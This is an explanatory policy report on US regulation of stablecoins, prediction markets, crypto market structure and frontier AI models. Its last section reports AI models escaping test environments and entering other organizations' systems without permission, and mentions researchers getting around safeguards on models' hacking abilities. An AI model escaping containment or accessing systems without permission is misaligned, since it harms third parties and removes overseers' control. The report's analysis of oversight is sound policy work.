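A stablecoin issuer usually keeps the interest on its reserves, whereas a fund passes it on to investors. An issuer with $40 billion of reserves earning 4 percent collects $1.6 billion a year. Earning 5 percent would bring in another $400 million, so the issuer has a strong reason to take more risk.

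Most holders can't redeem tokens with the issuer, which deals directly only with large customers. They sell them to each other on exchanges at the market price. If the price slips to 97 cents, a large customer can buy a million tokens for $970,000, redeem them for $1 million and keep $30,000. Purchases like this push the price back towards a dollar, but only while the issuer can pay.

### USDC in March 2023

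Circle, the issuer of USDC, answered mainly to state regulators, and no federal agency set rules for its reserves. It held most of them in short-term Treasury debt and the rest in banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, Circle had $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves there, almost all of it above the deposit insurance limit.

Holders learned about the deposit that night, and by Saturday USDC was trading at about 87 cents. Even if Circle had lost the entire deposit, it would have had almost 92 cents for each token, and if it had recovered 80 percent, more than 98 cents. The price fell below 92 cents partly because banks were closed for the weekend, so large customers couldn't redeem tokens for dollars, which usually corrects the price. Coinbase had also paused its own exchange of USDC for dollars, and holders couldn't be sure which bank would fail next.

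Circle promised to cover any shortfall with its own money. On Sunday evening federal officials announced that they would protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, and USDC was close to a dollar again on Monday. The amount of USDC in circulation still fell by about $10 billion before the end of the month.

The Treasury bills in USDC's reserves kept their value, but the bank deposits came close to taking losses. A public guarantee stopped the run, as it had for money market funds in 2008. The FDIC later charged banks for the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, so Circle benefited from the guarantee without paying for it.

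### The GENIUS Act

Congress passed the first federal stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. It allows three kinds of issuer.

| Issuer | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an insured bank or credit union | The parent's federal supervisor |
| Nonbank company with federal approval | OCC |
| Company with state approval | The state, up to $10 billion of tokens |

Every issuer must hold at least a dollar of reserves for each dollar of tokens. The reserves can be cash, bank deposits, Treasury debt maturing within 93 days, overnight repo backed by Treasury debt, or funds that hold these assets. The issuer must publish a breakdown of its reserves every month and can't lend them out to earn more. If it goes bankrupt, token holders have first claim on the reserves. Issuers also can't pay interest to holders, though banks and crypto firms are still fighting in Congress over whether exchanges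 may.

A state can supervise stablecoin issuers only if a committee of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC accepts that the state's rules are substantially similar to the federal ones. An issuer that grows beyond $10 billion of outstanding tokens has 360 days to come under joint state and federal supervision. Otherwise it must stop issuing new tokens until it falls back below $10 billion, unless the federal supervisor grants a waiver.

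### Each agency writes its own rules

The act left each agency to write detailed rules for its own issuers. The OCC proposed its rules in March 2026 and the FDIC in April. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) followed with two proposals on September 24, which completed what Law360's *Fed Pitches Stablecoin Issuer Rules In Latest Genius Act Push* called an initial phase of rulemaking. The Treasury is handling money laundering and sanctions separately.

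The FDIC tried to match its proposal to the OCC's, and the two agree on most points. Gibson Dunn found that they differ mainly in how they treat an issuer in trouble.

| Problem | OCC proposal | FDIC proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Holders ask to redeem over 10 percent of the tokens within a day | The issuer automatically gets seven days to pay | The issuer must ask the FDIC for more time |
| Reserves fall below the value of the tokens | No new tokens, then liquidation after 15 business days unless the OCC extends the deadline | The FDIC decides what to do |
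| Capital is too low for two quarters in a row | The issuer must wind down | The FDIC decides what to do |

The OCC's automatic penalties would make it harder for a supervisor to keep criticizing a weak firm without acting, as the OTS did with Washington Mutual. Its automatic delay is more worrying, because holders who know that payments will slow once redemptions pass 10 percent have a reason to get out before then. A similar SEC rule allowed money market funds to restrict withdrawals once they reached a threshold. In March 2020 investors withdrew faster from funds that were close to that threshold, and the SEC later stopped tying restrictions to it.

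The proposals also conflicted on deposit insurance. The OCC suggested that issuers with at least $25 billion of tokens should keep 0.5 percent of their reserves in insured deposits. The FDIC proposed to insure a total of only $250,000 of an issuer's deposits at each bank, however many people held its tokens. An issuer with $40 billion of reserves would need $200 million in insured deposits, which it would have to spread over 800 banks.

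Banks and technology firms disagree about much else in the law, but both urged the FDIC to remove the differences between its stablecoin rules and those of other regulators, according to Law360's *FDIC Urged To Align Stablecoin Rules With Other Regulators*. The OCC issued its final rule on October 21, three months after the deadline Congress had set. The rule takes effect on January 18, 2027, the same day as the act, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

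### A gap or a choice of regulator

In 2023 no federal rule would have stopped Circle from putting its reserves into risky loans. The GENIUS Act now forbids this for every issuer, whichever regulator it chooses. The choice of regulator is therefore less dangerous than it was for mortgage lenders, because the most important rule is in the statute and no agency can waive it to attract business.

But the act wouldn't necessarily have prevented USDC from losing its dollar peg in March 2023. Both proposals would cap an issuer's exposure to one bank at 40 percent of its reserves, and Circle had only about 8 percent at Silicon Valley Bank. Nearly all of that deposit would still be uninsured.

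The act also lets a new company seek approval from either the OCC or a state, and a bank can choose its charter with its stablecoin subsidiary in mind. The agencies' proposals were closest on what an issuer may own and furthest apart on what happens when it breaks the rules. A lenient supervisor can do the most harm when an issuer breaks the rules, so the final rules for those cases will affect whether firms shop around for a regulator more than the reserve rules will.

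### Prediction markets

The latest fight over pre-emption is about sports betting. Kalshi runs a CFTC-licensed exchange where customers trade contracts on whether something will happen. A customer who buys 100 contracts on a Baltimore win at 60 cents each pays $60 and collects $100 if Baltimore wins. A bet with a bookmaker could pay the same. The main difference is that a bookmaker takes the other side of the bet, while Kalshi mostly matches customers with each other.

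Kalshi argues that its contracts are swaps and that only the CFTC can regulate them. Two older laws help its case. One, from 2000, lets an exchange list a new contract by certifying that the contract follows the rules, without waiting for the CFTC's approval. The other, from 2010, added a broad definition of a swap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. The states reply that Congress was trying to prevent another AIG and did not mean to legalize sports betting nationwide. They argue that if any contract on an event with commercial consequences is a swap, an ordinary casino bet might be one too.

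The Third Circuit, the first appeals court to rule, voted 2 to 1 on April 6, 2026 to keep New Jersey from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi while the case continues. In Porter's (2026) opinion in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty*, the outcome depended heavily on how to describe the activity. States have always regulated gambling, so a court will hesitate to find that Congress took that power away. But Paul, Weiss' *A Divided Third Circuit Holds That the CFTC Has Exclusive Jurisdiction* explains that the majority defined the activity as trading on a federally licensed exchange. That definition makes the CFTC's exclusive power much easier to accept.

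Kalshi has now lost in three of the four appeals courts that have ruled. The Sixth Circuit ruled against it, and on August 28 the Ninth Circuit sided with Nevada and held that trading these sports contracts is gambling, according to CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win*. The Fourth Circuit ruled for Maryland by 2 to 1 on November 17. Raymond (2026) reports in *Kalshi loses bid to prevent Maryland from policing prediction market* that the two judges in the majority gave different reasons, and the third thought the contracts were swaps. Kalshi cited this disagreement and said there was no coherent legal argument against prediction markets.

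The CFTC has taken Kalshi's side. It sued nine states to stop them from regulating prediction markets, according to CBS News' *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?*, and in late October it also sued Utah. The next day, Utah charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, as Vladeck (2026) recounts in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*.

There is a decent case for a single national rulebook, because an exchange works better when all its customers can trade with each other. But the CFTC, like the OCC in 2004, has been more eager to override state rules than to write substitutes for them. States require bookmakers to have a licence, and many ban betting by anyone under 21. The CFTC can prohibit contracts that involve gaming if they are against the public interest, but the Third Circuit noted that the agency had not acted to review or prohibit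 any sports contract.

In June the CFTC proposed a definition of "gaming" in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). It approved the final version on December 4, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). In October it also proposed to write its claim of exclusive jurisdiction into its rules, as Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reported. Such a rule can't settle the dispute because it wouldn't bind the courts.

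The Supreme Court will probably step in, and Vladeck thought it might do so as soon as this term. Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia asked it in October to hear New Jersey's case (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). Three petitions were pending in early November.

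## The defeat of the CLARITY Act and the rules written without it

The Senate blocked the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act) on September 15, 2026. The bill would have given the CFTC the power to license ordinary crypto exchanges and written the boundary between the CFTC and the SEC into law. Only Congress can give a federal agency that licensing power, but the two agencies are now trying to do some of what the bill would have done under their existing powers.

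### Two committees, two definitions

The House version would have moved a token from the SEC's jurisdiction to the CFTC's once its blockchain was certified as "mature", according to the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*. "Mature" roughly meant that no person or group controlled the blockchain.

In the Senate, the Banking Committee oversees the SEC and the Agriculture Committee oversees the CFTC, so each wrote its own part of the bill. The Banking Committee's main category was the "ancillary asset", a token whose value depends on the managerial work of the people who launched it. The Agriculture Committee focused more on the token itself, defining a "digital commodity" essentially as an interchangeable token, other than a security or stablecoin, that people can hold and transfer to each other on a public blockchain without an intermediary.

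A token could fit both definitions. Bitcoin would be a digital commodity but not an ancillary asset, because nobody is in charge of it. A company share on a blockchain would be neither, because it is a security. A token from a startup that is still building its network would be both, so the SEC would oversee the startup and the CFTC would oversee the exchange where the token trades. Buyers on an exchange would get the startup's disclosures, and no judge would have to decide whether their trades were securities transactions, a question on which Manhattan judges disagreed in 2023.

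### One token under the July text

On July 22, 2026, Senate Republicans merged the two committees' bills (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text*, 2026).

The storage startup from the earlier example sells $10 million of tokens before its network works. Its tokens are ancillary assets, so the SEC oversees the sale and the startup has to publish information about the project. The SEC would also write insider-trading rules for ancillary assets, so an engineer who learned that the network had failed its tests could not sell tokens before the public found out.

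An exchange that then listed the token would have to register with the CFTC, which would write rules on capital, record-keeping, margin loans and the reuse of customers' assets. The National Futures Association, the futures industry's self-regulatory body, would write rules on conflicts of interest and the protection of customers' property. American exchanges could no longer decide for themselves how to store customers' bitcoin, and an examiner could check that the exchanges held it.

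Once the network works and the token's value no longer depends on the startup, the startup can stop reporting to the SEC. The CFTC keeps supervising the exchange.

Under the bill, the two agencies would still have had to write joint rules on the manipulation of ancillary assets and agree on how to supervise firms registered with both. The changes would also have been slow to arrive, because the main provisions would have taken effect 360 days after enactment and exchanges could have carried on as before until 180 days after the CFTC's registration rules took effect.

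The bill would also have given the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over the firms it registered. States could still have sued those firms for fraud and manipulation, but New York probably could no longer have applied much of its BitLicense rules to them.

### From the House to the Senate floor

| Date | Vote | Result | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | House of Representatives | Passed, 294 to 134 | 78 |
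| January 2026 | Senate Agriculture Committee, on its own bill | Approved, 12 to 11 | None |
| May 2026 | Senate Banking Committee | Approved, 15 to 9 | At least two |
| September 15, 2026 | Full Senate, on moving the merged bill forward | Failed, 49 to 50, with 60 needed | None |

Every Democrat who voted in September opposed the bill, as did four Republicans, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Winning back those four would have given the bill only 53 votes, so its sponsors needed at least seven Democrats.

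Supporters argued that a flawed law was better than none. Ryan VanGrack, vice chair of Coinbase, said that tens of millions of Americans were investing in products without clear oversight, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, called the bill the "next logical step" after the GENIUS Act, the 2025 stablecoin law. Opponents thought the industry was trying to write lenient rules into law while it had political allies in power.

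### What the senators disagreed about

One of the hardest disputes was over officials who profit from crypto. President Trump had launched his own meme coin, and his sons had helped found a crypto company, World Liberty Financial. The July text barred officials, federal employees and their spouses from issuing or sponsoring a token for payment. But an official who already had a token could comply by putting the direct interest in a blind trust, and the ban would have expired after January 20, 2029, the day Trump's term ends. It apparently would not have covered a business run by an official's grown children.

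Enforcement was also a problem because the text left it to the US attorney general, whom the president appoints. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that giving state attorneys general a role would almost certainly lead to lawsuits against the administration, and found it hard to see how the two sides could compromise on this.

The dispute over stablecoin yield was mostly between banks and exchanges. The GENIUS Act bars issuers from paying interest but doesn't clearly bar exchanges from paying customers who keep stablecoins with them. At 4 percent, a customer with $10,000 of stablecoins would earn $400 a year, while many checking accounts pay almost nothing. Banks warned that they would lose deposits and have less to lend. Coinbase, the largest American exchange, answered that banks wanted protection from competition. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support for the bill over limits on these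 payments, and the Banking Committee postponed its vote. By September Coinbase was campaigning for the bill.

Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is trading and lending software that runs on a blockchain without a company handling the trades. Its defenders said a programmer who publishes code never holds anyone's money and can't check customers' identities as a bank does. Opponents worried about money laundering, and about firms that call a platform decentralized while keeping control of it. The July text protected developers and required the SEC to look for actual control when deciding whether people were acting together to run a network.

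Critics had several complaints about investor protection. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, had warned that under the House bill an ordinary company might escape the SEC by putting its shares on a blockchain. Supporters replied that a share is still a share whatever technology records it. Senators tried to reassure critics with text that preserved investors' existing rights to sue and the power of federal and state authorities to pursue fraud.

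### How much of the fight was about jurisdiction

Most of these disputes would have arisen even with a single financial regulator. Senators would still have argued about the president's meme coin and about whether exchanges could pay something like interest. The dispute over DeFi is partly about the regulatory perimeter, but it concerns whether to regulate DeFi at all and has little to do with which agency would regulate it.

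The dispute over jurisdiction was about the CFTC, which would have overseen most of the crypto market under the bill. NPR reported critics' view that the industry had picked the smaller agency to avoid scrutiny, which crypto executives denied. Critics had said the same about the bill that FTX supported in 2022. By 2026 the CFTC was in a weaker position because it had only one commissioner. In July, PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026) still described the division between the agencies as politically central.

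Still, it probably did not decide the vote. In September 2025 a dozen Democratic senators published their terms for a crypto bill, and the first was to close the gap in spot trading. At least two Democrats then voted for the Banking Committee's text in May but against the merged bill in September, although the merged bill largely kept that committee's approach to tokens. This suggests that the main obstacle was something the committee had left unsettled, though a committee vote can simply mean that a senator wants to keep negotiating. The ethics rules fit that description of the obstacle best.

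Divided oversight may have done more harm through delay. Two committees had to write two bills, and Republicans merged them only a few weeks before the August recess and less than four months before the midterm elections. Each committee kept its own agency, which removed the main reason that earlier proposals to merge the SEC and the CFTC had failed. But this arrangement produced a bill of over 600 pages, which even required six banking and housing regulators to set up laboratories where firms could test AI products under lighter rules.

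### The SEC's proposal

The SEC (2026) proposed rules called Regulation Crypto Assets on August 18, almost a month before the vote. It had announced a public meeting to discuss them but cancelled it (*SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026) and approved the 402-page proposal without one.

The proposal has two exemptions from registration for startups that sell tokens. One lets a startup raise up to $5 million over four years. The other allows up to $75 million in any 12 months but requires financial statements and ongoing reports, according to RegAlert's (2026) summary of the official notice. The storage startup, which wants to raise $10 million, would have to use the larger exemption.

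The proposal would also give issuers a formal way out of securities law. The March 2026 interpretation left exchanges to work out for themselves when an issuer had finished or abandoned its promised work. Under the proposal, the issuer could file a Form TR certifying that it had done one or the other, as Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026) explains. The filing would give exchanges a date to rely on. But the issuer certifies this itself, and a startup that wants to stop reporting has a reason to declare its network finished early.

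The rules would also override state registration requirements for these token sales and some later trades. That could make it harder for a state to bring a case like the one Oregon brought against Coinbase after the SEC dropped its own.

None of this gives exchanges a federal supervisor for spot trading in tokens that are outside securities law.

### An offer of a loan

The CFTC's plan comes closer to filling the gap. On August 20 its chairman, Michael Selig, said that if the bill kept stalling, the agency might let exchanges register as a new type of futures exchange called a "crypto asset market", according to the law firm Orrick (2026). On October 5 the agency issued a release asking for public comments on a "comprehensive regulatory framework" (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Advanced Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026).

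The plan depends on the 2010 law on retail purchases with borrowed money, which contains the 28-day exception for delivery. In December 2025, the CFTC used that law to let the exchange Bitnomial list spot crypto that customers can buy with borrowed money. Morrison Foerster's *CFTC Announces Launch of First Leveraged Spot Cryptocurrency* called this a notable shift. The plan would go further by covering customers who don't borrow.

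Suppose an exchange's terms offer every customer a loan. One customer declines, buys $10,000 of bitcoin with their own money and leaves it on the exchange, which records the purchase only in its own books. The CFTC's preliminary view is that this trade could still fall under its jurisdiction, because the exchange offered a loan and has not actually delivered the bitcoin. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC Charts Federal Path for Retail Crypto Transactions and Cryptoasset Markets* (2026) identifies the offer as the basis for that jurisdiction.

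The agency has a reasonable argument, because the statute covers transactions "offered (even if not entered into)" with borrowed money. But a court could read those words as covering only the loan-financed purchase that the customer turned down, not the different purchase that the customer made. Judges no longer have to defer to the CFTC on such a question, and they may not be inclined to. In the stock perpetuals case, a federal judge refused to halt trading but warned that the agency had probably exceeded its authority, according to Basis Desk's *Trump Names SEC and CFTC Slate* (2026).

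| Purchase of $10,000 of bitcoin | Must the exchange have a CFTC licence? |
|---|---|
| The customer borrows $8,000 from the exchange, which keeps the bitcoin until the customer repays after several months | Yes, under the 2010 law |
| The customer pays in full and leaves the bitcoin on an exchange that offers loans | Perhaps, if the CFTC adopts its reading and the courts accept it |
| The customer pays in full and leaves the bitcoin on an exchange that offers no loans | No |
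| The exchange sends fully paid bitcoin to the customer's own wallet within 28 days | No |

An exchange can therefore choose whether to be federally licensed and examined by deciding whether to offer loans to traders. The CFTC acknowledges that it lacks power over genuine spot trading, and Morgan Lewis describes the plan as a federal option for exchanges. Many large exchanges may well join, since a licence might attract cautious customers and lending to traders is profitable. But an owner who meant to misuse customers' money would have good reason to stay out.

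The plan also links protection to borrowing, which makes trading riskier. A customer who buys $10,000 of bitcoin with $2,000 of savings loses the entire $2,000 if the price falls by 20 percent, while a customer who paid in full still has $8,000 of bitcoin. Better Markets cited the crash of October 10, 2025, after Trump threatened new tariffs on China, as an example of how borrowing amplifies swings in crypto prices. The group had urged the CFTC to keep ordinary spot trading off the exchanges it regulates until Congress gave the agency explicit authority, because customers might assume that futures rules protected them. The October plan addresses part of this objection by proposing rules for margin, custody and forced sales.

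The notice contains no draft rules. Comments are due on December 14, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Weighs Futures Rules for Fully Paid Bitcoin Trades With Financing Offers* (2026). The agency would then have to publish a proposal and take comments again before adopting any rules.

### What a later administration could undo

SEC chairman Paul Atkins supported the bill even as his agency wrote its own rules. According to Charltons Quantum, he said legislation was still needed to protect that work from "a future rogue regulator". Democrats could similarly argue that legislation is needed to constrain the current regulators.

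The agencies' measures differ in how long they would take to reverse. A new SEC could withdraw the March interpretation in a day, but repealing final rules often takes more than a year. A new president can now probably dismiss the commissioners at once, so repeal could start early. Tokens already sold under an exemption would normally stay legal even if the exemption were repealed.

A statute would be much harder to change, but it would not guarantee supervision. The CFPB kept its legal powers in 2026 while its leaders stopped using many of them, and a future CFTC could neglect its crypto exchanges in the same way.

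### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and the CLARITY Act will expire on January 3, 2027 unless the Senate acts first (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). In mid-November, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican sponsor, was still arguing that the bill closed a token loophole that Democrats had raised (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*).

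If the bill expires, supporters will have to start again in both chambers. The incoming majority may well want to regulate spot exchanges, since closing that gap was one of the Democrats' terms. It would also want stricter ethics rules, so Trump would have to sign a bill that limited his family's business, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

On November 12 Trump nominated two people each to the SEC and the CFTC. They include the first Democrats he has chosen for either agency in his second term, according to *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC’s empty commission seats* (Almazora, 2026). Kristin Johnson, a former CFTC commissioner, would join the SEC, and Steven Levine would replace Hester Peirce there, according to *White House Sends Four Nominees for CFTC and SEC Seats to Senate* (EconoTimes, 2026). If the Senate confirms the two CFTC nominees, Selig will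 have colleagues who can vote against him when the agency decides how to handle spot trading.

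## How oversight of AI is divided in the United States

No federal agency licenses AI models, just as none licenses spot crypto exchanges. Agencies that already oversee an industry can regulate AI used in that industry. Newer bodies deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but federal oversight of these models relies mostly on companies' consent.

### The sector regulators

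The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has some of the strongest powers, because companies generally need its permission before they sell software that diagnoses or treats disease. This system suits AI poorly because a developer may want to retrain it every few months. Under 2024 FDA guidance, a company applying to sell software that spots tumours on scans can describe the changes it expects to make later and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

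Carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, without needing the government's permission first. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can later investigate defects and order recalls. In 2021 the agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

Bank supervisors treat AI as one more kind of model. The basic approach comes from 2011 guidance, in which the Federal Reserve and the OCC advised banks to have people who did not build a model test it, and to keep comparing its predictions with what happens. The guidance isn't binding, but an examiner can still criticize a badly tested model as an unsafe practice. Lenders must also follow Regulation B, a binding rule that entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons, whatever software the lender used.

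The SEC oversees AI through its ordinary rules on honesty and duties to clients. In 2024 it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. A year later it dropped a proposed rule on software that steers investors towards choices that profit the firm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive practices in most other businesses, though not in banks. In a 2023 settlement it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, because the chain's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

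These agencies mostly regulate the firm that uses AI for a particular purpose, and they have much less power over the company that trained the underlying model.

### Who oversees frontier models

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Under agreements with developers | No |
| Federal testing framework from the June 2026 executive order | Final since August, but unpublished | No |
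| Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models | Imposed June 12, relaxed by June 30 | Yes, though their legal basis was doubtful |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed September 29; first deadlines December 31 | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Yes, from then |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. It tests models when developers agree, but it cannot demand access to a model or block its release.

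In an executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, to design a testing framework. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department is only to be consulted.

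Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also concerns only a model's cyberattack and defence capabilities, so a model that posed no cyber risk but was very good at designing biological viruses might not be covered.

The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, according to a top official (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The government finished its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

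CISA may struggle to do its share of the work. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reports that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third. It also points out that the order does not settle who makes the decision if testers and the developer still disagree when the 30 days run out.

### The export-control letter

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The letter followed another company's warning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans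 at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored Fable worldwide about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026).

The official in charge of export controls told a House committee that the decision had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). So the department with only a consultative role in testing used binding power on its own.

The department probably lacked that power. Export law covers the "release" of controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the technology, which is mainly the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The department could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions. But its own rules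 do not treat potential access as a release, and for years it had advised companies that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23.

The letter probably influenced other companies anyway. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials cleared it for general release on July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the testing programme is now voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal think tank that often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

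Few companies would ignore a request after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In one way this arrangement is harsher than a licensing law, because the public can't read the standard a model has to meet. But it is also more fragile, because it depends partly on the threat of using a power that a court might find the department never had.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

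- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during both training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
- A committee of independent board members that receives reports from all the others.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are due to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, because each company "will aim" to have the committee meet by that date, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

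Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no legal duties. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The minimum standards are also internal, so a company could meet the January deadline with weak ones. Microsoft, which also develops advanced models, did not sign.

### California, New York and pre-emption

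California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

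The duty to follow a published framework could give the White House accord some legal force. If a company commits in its framework to a yearly outside audit of its controls and then skips the audit, California can seek a penalty.

New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It puts a new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that created the BitLicense for crypto firms.

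The administration has tried to get rid of some state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

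Congress can override state laws, but an executive order alone cannot. In June 2026, House members of both parties proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). If Congress did this without keeping duties like those California imposes, it would remove most of the binding rules written specifically for frontier models. The OCC did something similar in 2004, when it exempted national banks from state mortgage laws and applied less extensive rules of its own.

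### One model from training to the clinic

Suppose a California company with $2 billion of annual revenue trains a model large enough to come under SB 53. It uses the model internally for six months and then releases it. A bank builds a lending tool on the model, and another company uses it to build software that analyzes X-rays.

| Stage | Who can demand information | Who can inspect | Who can stop it |
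|---|---|---|---|
| Training | California; the FTC on consumer and competition matters | No safety regulator, unless the developer agrees | No safety regulator |
| Use inside the developer | The same | No safety regulator, unless the developer agrees | Perhaps the Commerce Department, for foreign staff |
| Public release | The same, plus New York from January | The NSA and its partners, if the developer agrees | Perhaps the Commerce Department; the FTC if the product deceives or harms consumers |
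| Bank's lending tool | Bank supervisors and the CFPB | Bank supervisors and the CFPB | Bank supervisors; the CFPB if the tool breaks consumer law |
| X-ray software | FDA | FDA | FDA |

The company does not need anyone's permission to start training. President Biden's 2023 executive order directed the Commerce Department to make developers report on training runs of this size, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. California requires the company to publish a framework, but the framework does not need the state's approval.

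When the company releases the model, the NSA may already have tested it, California expects a report, and the Commerce Department might decide that the model is too dangerous to make available to foreigners. The company could soon have to report an incident separately to California and New York, by different deadlines, but these state laws don't require it to report to a federal agency.

Regulators have much firmer powers over the bank. Its supervisor can ask for test results, interview the staff who run the lending tool and order the bank to stop using it. If the bank can't work out why the model turned down an applicant, it can't give the reasons that Regulation B requires. A 1962 law also lets bank supervisors examine firms that perform certain services for banks, though it is unclear how far that power covers a developer that sells the same model to everybody. The federal regulator of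 credit unions has lacked a similar power since 2001.

The maker of the X-ray software needs the FDA's clearance, but a doctor could show the same X-ray to the developer's chatbot, which the FDA has never reviewed. The FDA's authority depends largely on what a company markets its product for, and the developer markets the chatbot for general use.

If the developer updates the model and the new version misses slightly more fractures and wrongly refuses more people with short credit histories, the FDA can act against the software maker and a bank supervisor can act against the bank. Neither has clear authority to make the developer repair the model, and no one is responsible for noticing that the two faults have the same cause. The bank and the software maker can protect themselves with contracts that let them keep the old version, but they have to arrange this before the update.

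### Models that stay inside the company

In this example, the model is supervised least in the six months before release. Sector regulators have no product to examine, and the 30-day federal testing window opens only when the developer plans to share the model with outside partners. The developer may ask the government to examine the model earlier, but the window never opens if the developer never releases the model.

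AI models can cause harm before anyone buys them. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test environment and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments. Federal law bans unauthorized access to computers, and the June order directed prosecutors to prioritize cases involving AI. But the offence generally requires intent, which is hard to show when engineers meant to keep a model contained and failed.

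SB 53 is the main binding law aimed at these risks. It requires a large developer's framework to cover the dangers of internal use, including the chance that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

These duties give California information but not control. Developers write the summaries themselves, and the law provides for no examiners to visit and check them. A $1 million penalty is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for the company in the example. The definition of a critical incident is also narrow, covering a loss of control that injures or kills someone and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. If a model broke into a stranger's server during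 a test but hurt nobody, the incident might not count.

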